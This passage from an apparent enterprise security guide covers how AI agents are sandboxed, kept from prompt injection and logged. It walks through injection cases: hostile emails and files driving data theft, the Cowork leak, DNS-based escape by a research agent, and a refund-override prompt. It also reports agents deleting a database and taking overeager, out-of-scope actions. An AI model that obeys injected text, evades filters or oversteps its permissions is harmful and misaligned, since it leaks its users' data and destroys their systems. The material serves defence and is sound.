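5. The proxy removes the key from the reply in case the site repeats it.

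If the agent follows instructions in a hostile email and sends its key to a stranger, the stranger gets at most a useless string. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a commercial service that also attaches credentials outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a similar option, but unless the administrator names the sites for a key, the proxy will send that key to any site on the allowed list.

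A proxy prevents theft of the key but not misuse. If the key allows deletion, a misled agent can send a deletion request and the proxy will add the key as usual, so the key's permissions still have to be narrow. But an attacker can use the key only through the proxy and only while the sandbox is running, whereas the attackers who stole Drift's tokens could use them from their own machines for ten days.

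### Denying connections by default

A deny-by-default rule blocks every outgoing connection except those the firm has approved. In Ghosh's system, the sandbox has no network card, and its only route out is a channel to the proxy. Suppose the example firm's assistant runs a script in such a sandbox to download a supplier's price list:

1. The script gives the proxy the name of the supplier's site. It cannot look up the site's numerical address itself.
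2. The proxy checks the name against the list of allowed sites.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address. It refuses internal addresses and those of cloud metadata services, which can issue credentials to programs on a cloud server.
4. A separate policy service, which the agent cannot reach, allows or refuses the connection and records the decision.
5. If the name is not on the list, the policy service decides first, and then a person has two minutes to approve the connection. Only after that does the proxy look up and check the address.
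6. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so nobody can redirect the name in the meantime. It also checks that the encrypted connection is for the site the script requested.

If the policy service stops responding, the proxy refuses all new connections. The proxy delays the lookup in step 5 because a lookup can carry out data hidden in the name. Ghosh cites a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover.

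Claude Code's list of allowed sites also starts empty. By default, it may ask the employee to approve each new site, so security again depends on the employee's judgement. An administrator can lock the list so that the proxy blocks all other sites. OpenShell can also apply different rules to programs in the same sandbox, for example by letting the agent reach GitHub while blocking a download tool that the agent has started.

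### Three failures and their repairs

In the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude Code stole cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This was a failure of isolation as much as of the model. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either through a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or through egress control that blocked the transfer. Anthropic does not report repeating the exercise with these controls. A firm also cannot assume it has the file boundary, because sandboxed commands can read credential files by default.

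Another weakness was that Claude Code could run code before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a developer opened a project containing settings written by an attacker. Claude Code read the settings as it started and ran commands in them before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a folder like a request arriving from the internet.

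Claude Code's sandbox now stops commands from editing the files that control the agent's own settings, because otherwise a misled agent could give itself more access in the next session. If the administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores any project settings that would loosen it.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent send other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy let the files through because Anthropic's servers were on the allowed list, since Cowork cannot work without contacting them.

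Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the flaw first became known in Claude Code in October 2025, and that PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. According to The Decoder, the demonstrated leak worked on both Anthropic's weakest model and Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time.

Anthropic has since added a second proxy, which accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so requests for any other account fail. This proxy is inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to bypass it.

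### What an allowed destination permits

After the Cowork leak, Anthropic concluded that each entry on its allowed list grants the agent every function available at that destination. It had previously thought of the list as a set of places the agent could safely contact. Clinton calls an allowed list the strongest control against prompt injection, reasoning that an attacker has nowhere to receive the data if the firm has chosen every destination. The Cowork leak is a counterexample, because anyone, including an attacker, can open an account at many of the services a firm would approve.

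Docker, which makes container software, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com also allows access to everything other users have put there. Some services also fetch material from other sites on request. Ghosh gives the example of a service that supplies packages for the Go programming language, which an agent could use to pass data to a site that is not on the list of allowed domains.

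The example firm could therefore write a narrower rule for each destination:

| Destination | What the agent needs | What allowing the whole domain adds | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Answers to prompts | Uploads to a stranger's account | Accept only the firm's own credential |
| Code-sharing site | One project's files | Posting to public projects | Allow downloads from that project only |
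| Package service | Approved packages | Requests passed on to other sites | Use an internal copy of the packages |
| Cloud storage | The firm's reports | Uploads to other customers' storage | Allow only the firm's storage area |

To enforce rules like these, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, because otherwise it can see the name of the site but not the account or the page. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. Decryption breaks some programs and gives the proxy access to confidential text, so the firm has to protect the proxy as well. Data can leak even if a rule allows only downloads, because the address of a requested page can contain data. In the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, the agent requested a web address that contained the stolen information.

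Limiting how much data an agent can send would reduce how much a thief could steal. If a typical document contained 50 kilobytes of text and the example firm let an agent send 1 megabyte an hour to sites other than the model provider, a thief could take about 20 documents an hour instead of 36,000. Compressing the documents would let the thief take more, and some legitimate uploads would need an exception.

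### Local and remote connectors

A connector adds someone else's software to the system, and that software can contain harmful code or bring hostile text to the model. The usual checks on outside software, such as reading the code and verifying who published it, deal only with harmful code. A connector to GitHub can pass all of these checks and still deliver a document that an attacker wrote.

The firm can inspect a local connector, which runs on the employee's machine, and keep using the version it inspected. But a local connector often has more access than the agent's commands. Claude Code runs local connectors outside its sandbox, with all the employee's access. Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some had to work with other programs on the computer. It leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. Apache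 Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes an open-source project's sandboxing. It lists a malicious local connector among the attacks the sandboxing does not stop, and recommends checking regularly which connectors are installed.

A remote connector runs on the vendor's servers, so it cannot read files on the laptop directly. However, the vendor, or an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems, can change the connector at any time after the firm has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It recommends treating all others as untrusted and testing them on invented data first, though such a test cannot rule out later changes in a connector's behaviour.

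A gateway that blocks unreviewed actions cannot detect when a vendor starts copying the data it receives through an unchanged action. For sensitive work, the firm can run its own copy of the connector if the vendor allows this, or limit which records the connector receives. In Cowork, an administrator must enable each connector before employees can link their accounts to it. A similar rule might have prevented an employee from connecting Context.ai to Vercel's systems, but only if it covered outside tools as well as the firm's own agent.

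### Damage inside the boundary

A sandbox does not protect the files the agent is allowed to change. *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent with a writable project folder can modify the code in it, and that any network access can leak data the agent can read. If an employee gives Cowork a folder of contracts, a misled agent could insert a wrong delivery date in every contract without leaving the sandbox.

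Cowork offers three levels of access to a folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. Read and write access is often more than a task needs. An agent summarising the contracts needs only read access to their folder if it can save the summary somewhere else. Blocking deletion helps prevent accidents, but an agent that can write may still be able to overwrite a file with nonsense, so the firm should keep earlier versions where the agent cannot reach them.

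Ghosh's system gives the agent a copy of the project to work on, so any damage does not immediately reach the original. When the agent finishes, the system lists the changes and checks each file against the firm's policy before updating the original. Changes to files that control automatic processes, such as the release of new software, need explicit permission. The policy check can catch a change to a file the agent should not have edited, but it is much less likely to catch an error, such as a wrong date, in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

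Isolation can also hide the agent's activity from security software on the laptop, which makes separate logging more important.

### Testing the boundary

Willison (2026), who writes about AI software, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for him to know how far to trust them. A firm can test its own sandbox, but the agent has to run the tests, because a command that an employee types may run outside the sandbox. The tests should try to send invented data to outside servers and accounts that the firm owns, so that the firm can check the servers' records to see whether anything arrived.

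| Test | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Contact a test server that is not on the allowed list | The proxy refuses or waits for approval, and the server receives nothing |
| Look up the name of an unlisted test site | The site's name server records no lookup |
| Contact the cloud metadata service | The proxy refuses |
| Contact a production database | The connection fails |
| Read the places where credentials are normally kept | The agent finds nothing, or only placeholders |
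| Send a placeholder to its intended site, then to another allowed site | The login works at the intended site and fails at the other |
| Upload a test file to a second account at an approved service | The proxy refuses |
| Write a file outside the permitted folder | The write fails, or the file disappears with the sandbox |
| Open a link in the permitted folder that points to a file outside it | The agent cannot read the file |
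| Open a project whose settings would create a harmless marker file | No file appears before the user agrees to trust the folder |
| Save a file, end the session and start another as a different user | The second user's agent cannot find the file |
| Disable a component that the sandbox needs | The agent refuses to start |
| Add an action to a test connector after its approval | The agent cannot use the action until someone reviews it |

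In January, Cowork would have failed the test of uploading to a second account. A sandbox with that flaw can still pass every other test in the table.

Automated tests of this kind are quick. In October 2026, Ghosh's system passed all 13 of its own checks in 28.5 seconds, including the time to start the virtual machine. The firm could therefore repeat its tests after every update to the agent, the sandbox or the allowed list. But a script tests only the routes its writer thought of, so the 13 passes show only that the known exits were closed. Ghosh has not yet tested whether a capable agent told to find a way out would find another.

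## Preventing hostile text from triggering consequential actions

An agent in a well-built sandbox can still email a confidential contract to the wrong person if sending mail is part of its job. The firm therefore has to control what can trigger actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying, deleting, publishing or sending data outside. The danger is greatest when an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can act or send messages, because a stranger's text can then direct it to misuse the firm's data. Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta".

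### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October 2025, turns this observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Either a person approves its actions or the firm uses another reliable check.

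The example firm's assistant has all three, because it reads outside mail, opens confidential documents and sends messages. The firm could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | How the firm could do it | What employees would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Let the assistant read mail only from approved senders | Help with mail from new customers |
| Private data | Keep company documents and customer records away from the assistant | Replies that depend on those records |
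| Power to act | Let it write only to colleagues, or only after an employee approves the draft | Fast replies and unattended work |

An agent can also switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

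Saved memory weakens the rule, because the rule applies to one session at a time. Anthropic warns that once a hostile instruction reaches a memory file or shared workspace, the agent reloads it at every start. An assistant that browses the web on Monday and reads customer records on Tuesday may therefore combine all three properties, even though neither session does. Approved senders are not always safe either, since an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox.

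An agent can also satisfy the rule and still do great damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed no untrusted input. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that an agent may still pass on false information. For example, an agent that cannot make payments may include an attacker's bank details in a summary, and an employee may then pay the attacker.

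### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Many useful tasks need all three properties, so researchers have designed agents in which hostile text cannot determine the agent's action, even if it misleads a model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the main techniques through a series of email tasks.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. An ordinary agent reads the emails before deciding its next step, so a hostile email can influence that decision. But the agent can plan both steps from the employee's request alone, because it does not need to read the emails to pass them on. The harness stores the emails under a placeholder name and inserts the text only when it sends the message.

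If the employee wants a summary, a model has to read the emails. The harness can give them to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and store the summary under another placeholder. It never passes the emails or the summary to the main model. Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023. A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return a blank one, but it cannot change who receives the summary.

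Other tasks depend on what the emails contain. The employee might ask the assistant to create a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting. The harness then allows the quarantined model to give the main model only a yes or no answer about whether there is a request. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting with a false yes, but could not pass new instructions to the main model through that answer.

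The harness should treat everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted. Anthropic warns that developers who trust a second agent's output more than raw tool results, because it came from their own system, open a new route for prompt injection. The remaining technique is therefore to track where each piece of data came from.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines a fixed plan, a quarantined model and data tracking. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts fit together. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL assistant to find Bob's address in recent mail and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm:

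1. A privileged model reads the request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the mail and tags the text with its source and the people who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the mail to a quarantined model and asks for Bob's address.
4. One email falsely states that Bob's address has changed. This fools the quarantined model, which returns the attacker's address.
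5. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from untrusted mail.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the firm's policy for the mail tool. The policy requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter refuses to send the message.

Because the plan was fixed, the hostile email could not add a step to the program, such as forwarding the inbox. But without the tag, the program would still have sent the message to the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a similar mail task, in which the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted after a quarantined model extracts it.

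The policy would also refuse Bob's real address, because it would have the same tag. To avoid this, the employee could type the address in the request, or the program could look it up in a company directory that outsiders cannot edit.

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that analyses an alert at length and then tries to disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps every path the program could take and checks the firm's rules before the program starts. For the message to Bob, the rule could be

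on every path: send(*r*) ⇒ trusted(*r*),

where *r* is the recipient. CaMeLoT treats anything from the quarantined model as the least trustworthy kind of data, so the plan fails before the agent has read any mail. The privileged model then receives a description of the failing path and writes a new plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

CaMeL also relies on the employee's request being trustworthy. It would probably not have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where an employee pasted in the attacker's prompt, because the privileged model would have written its program from that prompt. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, raise this weakness and several practical ones. Each call to the quarantined model adds one or two seconds, by their figures for GPT-4, so checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Each tool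 also needs its own policy, and a firm with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Data can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number, for example, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

### Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also tracks data, but its main model plans one step at a time. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and

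readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one report, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

Ordinary software can check each tool call against two rules before the call runs. The first rule allows a consequential action only if untrusted data has not influenced that action. The second lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it, which limits a leak even where the firm does not apply the first rule. A firm can also relax the first rule for part of a call, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing text from a web search in the body of the message.

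FIDES hides a tool's result behind a placeholder only if showing it would make the main model's context untrusted. The model can open the hidden text, but the software then treats the model's decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. FIDES is more flexible than a plan written in advance, because the model can adapt to any result that is safe to show. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still be able to infer some of what it has read.

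### Progent's tool policies

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool and the values in the call, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It does not track data. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent gathers more information.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model changes the rules to allow posts only to that name. The agent then reads an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

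This could fool the model that writes the rules as well as the agent. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that compares the old and new rules mathematically. It applies an update automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows and *P′* is the proposed policy. Restricting the Slack recipient passes this test. Adding a rule for sending mail does not, so someone has to approve it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

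| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the main model plans | Once, before reading anything | Step by step | Step by step |
| Whether it reads untrusted text | No | Yes, but it then loses consequential actions | Yes |
| What software checks before an action | The source and permitted readers of each value | The same, and whether untrusted text influenced the decision | The tool and the values |
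| Main weakness | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds | Depends on accurate labels | Hostile text can misuse any call the rules allow |

Progent is probably the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent, because it works between the agent and its tools. But a rule that allows messages to a colleague does not restrict where their content comes from, so a hostile email could still cause the agent to send that colleague a phishing link.

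### What the tests found

Researchers often compare these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Some runs include a prompt injection, so the benchmark measures how often attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. The version that Costa and colleagues used in 2025 had 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against an agent using FIDES and its policies. However, average task completion across the four environments fell sharply, from 84% to 50%. Adding only the policies to the ordinary agent reduced completion to 42%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the policy-only agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16, which suggests that better models lose less performance under these restrictions.

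The perfect security score is partly due to how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it could wrongly mark one as trusted, and an attack through that field could succeed.

Shi and colleagues, also using GPT-4o, report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion stayed about the same. They automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Tallam and Miller give a 67% completion rate for CaMeL, but their citation for it points to a different paper, so the figure is weak evidence.

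These results come from an easier benchmark. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (*ROPE*, August 2026) tested CaMeL, Progent and their own system, also called ROPE, on AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks involving software projects, shopping and daily life. Many of the tasks require the agent to change its plan as it finds new information.

| Defence | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: tasks completed | Qwen3-235B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed |
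|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 17.1% | 10.0% |
| ROPE | 0.3% | 45.0% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so its security score means little here. It probably failed the tasks because they often require the agent to take a recipient or a next step from something it reads, which CaMeL restricts. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 4 of the 60 tasks and ROPE completed 27, compared with 32 for an agent with no defence.

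ROPE does better because it decides for each task which sources may supply each sensitive value. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document that Lily has shared and email her the summary. Before the agent reads anything, a model given only the request and trusted account details lists Lily as an accepted source. Ordinary software then allows the agent to write to Lily's address because that address appears in an email whose sender the mail system has verified. An address that appears only in an attacker's email fails the check, however persuasive the email is.

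The same method fails when the only source is one an attacker could have written. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill. The supplier's account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE blocked the payment because it could not tell a real bill from a forged one. ROPE also does little to check the wording of messages. Of the 51 basic attacks that succeeded across both benchmarks, 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, in something the agent sent to a legitimate recipient. Another 23 affected only what the agent told the user.

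Filters that try to recognise hostile text generally became much less reliable once attackers could adapt their wording to get past them.

Independent researchers need to confirm ROPE's advantage, because three of its five authors also helped create AgentDyn. The advantage was also smaller on AgentDojo, where 3.7–4.6% of attacks succeeded against ROPE and Progent again completed many tasks. The comparison did not include FIDES. All these tests used agents running on models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are harder to fool and better at planning, so the completion rates in particular may be out of date.

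### When human approval helps

A person can resolve some of the cases that these systems refuse. For example, an employee who handles the electricity account can check whether the number on the bill matches last month's. But human approval works badly as a general defence. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not show how many approvals were mistakes. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

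Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent and interrupting it can work when it spends an hour writing code that someone will review. This would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

The best way to reduce this fatigue is to ask less often. The sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% by letting the agent act freely where it could do little harm. Tallam and Miller suggest dividing actions by risk. An agent could read openly available data after a basic check, but would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own workspace. External or irreversible actions would need stronger approval.

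Suppose each of the example firm's 2,000 employees has an assistant that sends 20 messages a day to people outside the firm. If every message needed approval, employees would have to make 40,000 decisions a day. If the firm required approval only for addresses it had never written to, and these made up one message in 40, each employee would see a request about every two days. A known customer could still be an attacker, so the firm would also need to block messages that contain other customers' data.

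Approval is also a useful safeguard only if the reviewer can understand what will happen. Most office staff can easily understand a request to send a named contract to a particular outside address, but not a shell command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. The approval screen should take the address, amount and attachments directly from the pending action, because a misled agent might describe them wrongly.

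The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to judge the action. A manager may understand that an agent's request would change a supplier's bank details but not know whether the new details are genuine. Someone in accounts could check by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. If the agent works overnight, the firm can hold such actions until the morning. Meta concedes that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background work.

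Automatic review avoids fatigue but still makes mistakes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic reviewer catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, meaning actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent attempted 12 such actions in a month, about two would get through. The rate depends heavily on the cases tested. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions. Automatic review is useful for the many small actions that nobody would examine carefully, but a firm should not rely on it for a large payment.

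### Google's refund agent

Ordinary software can enforce some limits better than a person or a model can. In August 2026, Google published an open-source customer-support agent that demonstrates this. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* says the agent normally reads a return request, writes a short program to calculate any deduction, records the refund in a database and confirms it to the customer.

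In the demonstration, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that reveals the server's environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys. Google does not rely on the agent's instructions to prevent this, and places three controls outside the model:

| Control | What it does | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks incoming prompts and outgoing tool calls against fixed rules, including transaction limits | Judge whether a refund within the limits is deserved |
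| Sandbox | Runs the agent's code with no network access and stops it after five seconds | Stop a refund that the agent requests through its normal tool |
| Signatures | Link each database change to the agent that made it and reveal later tampering | Stop a misled agent from signing a bad refund |

The gateway could block the $10,000 refund by recognising the customer's message as an attempt to override the agent's instructions, but a reworded message might get through. The gateway's limit on refunds is more reliable because the amount is still $10,000 however the customer phrases the request. The signatures protect against tampering with the database. If someone changes a $149 refund to $10,000 there, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert.

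The wording of the limit matters. A general limit of $500 per refund would let the customer take $500 for a $149 order. A limit equal to the order's value would still allow repeated refunds, and 67 refunds of $149 come to $9,983. The firm could prevent both by requiring

new refund ≤ amount paid − earlier refunds,

with all the figures coming from the order database and not from the conversation. A customer could still get $149 for goods that never came back, so the firm might also require a warehouse scan of the return.

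Google recommends testing such rules automatically after every change to the prompt or model. The demonstration shows how the controls fit together, but Help Net Security reports no success or error rates for it.

### The cost of separating proposal from execution

In accounting, separation of duties means that the person who proposes a payment cannot also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to agents that run commands on a computer and measures the drawbacks. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate uses fixed rules and no language model.

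Jing tested several versions on 117 disguised commands, many of which used alternative names for protected files or folders to get past the rules.

| Set-up | Disguised commands that got through |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% |
| Separate roles, without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| Separate roles, with a sandbox | 7.7% |

The last improvement comes entirely from the sandbox, so a firm that separated the roles without isolating the agent would get much less protection.

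The main drawback was that the full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox rather than the gate, because the sandbox let the agent write to fewer places. A firm could probably avoid some of these refusals by giving both controls the same list of permitted folders. The gate added little delay, taking 4–6 milliseconds to check an action when its records were empty, and it used no paid model.

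Jing also instructed three language models to seek approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge a sample of the cases. Claude Opus 5 let through 90% of the disguised commands, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent would approve its own request, so these figures exaggerate the risk where a person is present. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its decisions.

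The figures for the full system come from one researcher working on one Windows computer, and the 7.7% relies partly on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran the commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that properly tested it (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are similar, but these were not the same five commands that the model had predicted. In one case, the agent deleted a file outside its permitted folder because the file was on a different drive.

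The tests also exposed two errors in the approval process. At first, the gate did not tie its approval to the exact file that would run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. Two of seven such attempts deleted a test file. An approval could also work more than once. Jing fixed both errors by making each approval valid only once and only for the exact contents the gate had checked. Likewise, approval of a $149 refund to one customer should not work for another amount, another customer or a second refund.

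Separation fails if the agent that proposes an action can influence whoever approves it. Jing cites a warning that agents can bypass the principle by sending requests through one another. If the example firm used one agent to prepare payments and another to approve them, a hostile invoice could mislead both. The approving agent would need to check the payment against the purchase order and supplier records, without reading the invoice or any message from the first agent.

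## Logging AI activity and detecting misuse

Some attacks will get past these checks, so a firm also needs logs to detect misuse and find out afterwards what happened. The list below follows OpenAI's minimum for what to log about each action and adds the values in each call.

| What to record | What an investigator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Who started the task | Whether an insider asked for the action |
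| Which agent acted, and on which task | Whether the employee or the agent did it |
| The tool and the values in the call | Whether a payment went to a supplier or an attacker |
| The destination | Whether an upload was a backup or a theft |
| The policy decision and any approval | Whether a control allowed the action or never checked it |
| The resulting effect | Whether the action succeeded |

A tool's name alone can be misleading evidence that an attack succeeded. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same test records in two ways. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7%, while also checking the values in each call gave 1.2%. A security team that searched its logs only for tool names could overcount successful attacks in the same way.

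AI agents should not be able to edit logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Either measure would have stopped the patching agent in their hypothetical example from deleting the firewall logs.

### Joining the logs in the SIEM

An investigator usually needs three kinds of log. The harness's log helps explain why the agent acted and which credentials it used. The gateway's log shows what the agent attempted and under whose authority, and endpoint logs show the state of the laptop or server at the time. The firm sends all three to its SIEM, but they are hard to match unless they share identifiers. Claude Code, for example, gives one ID to everything that follows from a prompt and another to each tool call. An optional tracing feature, still in beta, can pass an identifier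 on to commands and remote connectors so that their logs can include it.

Claude Code exports its logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending monitoring data from one system to another. Anthropic's documentation describes what the export contains by default:

- the session, the time and, for employees signed in with a Claude account, their identity
- whether Claude Code accepted or rejected each tool call, and whether a person or an automatic setting decided
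- whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how much data went in and came out
- the model, the number of tokens and the estimated cost

The default export omits the text of prompts and answers, and the values in tool calls. It also replaces the names of the firm's own connectors with "mcp_tool". As a result, it often lacks the destination, which the minimum list requires. An administrator can turn on tool details or get the destination from the gateway's log.

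If employees reach the model through an API key or a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the firm has to add their identities to the logs itself. A project's settings can switch off log export unless the administrator has locked it on, so a malicious project could stop the agent from sending logs of its activity.

Microsoft's audit records for Copilot come closer to meeting the minimum. They list the user, the agent, the files it opened, the sensitivity labels of those files and any policy that blocked access. They also flag files in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. Combining records from different vendors is still awkward. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which sets standard names for the fields, had the status "Development" as of April 2026.

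### A blocked attempt and a completed leak

Suppose a buyer at the example firm asks an assistant to summarise new mail from suppliers. One email contains hidden instructions to send a confidential contract to the attacker. The SIEM might hold this sequence, in which every entry belongs to task 481:

| Time | Log | Call | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Harness | – | Buyer starts task 481 |
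| 09:14:05 | Harness | 1 | Read supplier mail: allowed, succeeded |
| 09:14:09 | Harness | 2 | Open contract 204 (Confidential): allowed, succeeded |
| 09:14:12 | Harness | 3 | Email contract 204 to an unknown address: refused |
| 09:14:15 | Harness | 4 | Upload contract 204 to an approved storage service: allowed |
| 09:14:15 | Endpoint | 4 | Assistant starts an upload program |
| 09:14:16 | Gateway | 4 | 48 KB sent to a storage account that is not the firm's |
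| 09:14:17 | Harness | 4 | Upload succeeded |

Call 3 was blocked. The harness recorded a refusal and no result, which is also how a rejected call appears in Claude Code's logs. A log export can fail, so a missing result does not prove that no message was sent. The investigator should confirm that the mail server has no such message.

Call 4 was a leak, but the harness's log alone shows a successful upload to an approved service. Only the gateway's record shows that the account belonged to someone else, and the gateway can record this only if it decrypts the traffic.

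### Fixed rules and unusual volume

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a defined event occurs, such as an agent sending a confidential file outside the organisation after reading a stranger's email. Rules are predictable and easy to explain, but they miss attacks that nobody has thought of. Claude Code exports the events, but Anthropic leaves it to the customer to write the rules and decide what counts as unusual.

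Rules about behaviour also cannot reliably distinguish an agent from its user. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour flagged both or neither. The paper's detector flagged only the agent, because it also checked whether each one was contacting a known AI service. This check would help a firm find agents that employees have connected without approval, but it does not show whether an approved agent has been misled.

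Another method compares an agent's activity with what is normal for its role. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured how much data each account usually read from each database table at each hour. Alerts on departures from these baselines caught 29 of 39 simulated thefts (74%) and added no false alarms. A version that ignored the time of day raised alerts about nightly backups. In the same study, behavioural signals used alone raised far too many alerts, but they became precise when the system gave more weight to rare signals and added them up for each account.

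A patient attacker can stay below a volume limit. Suppose an employee's assistant normally opens 200 documents a day and the SIEM raises an alert at 400. An attacker who takes an extra 150 a day could copy all 8,000 of the employee's documents in 54 days. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) warns that statistical baselines can also become less sensitive when odd behaviour persists, because that behaviour becomes part of the baseline. The firm can reduce this problem by setting limits for each role and not raising them automatically as an employee's activity increases.

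### Inspecting tool results

Rules and baselines usually examine events after they happen. A firm can also have a small, fast model check each tool result before the agent reads it. Anthropic prefers this approach, even though it adds a delay, because once a hostile result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

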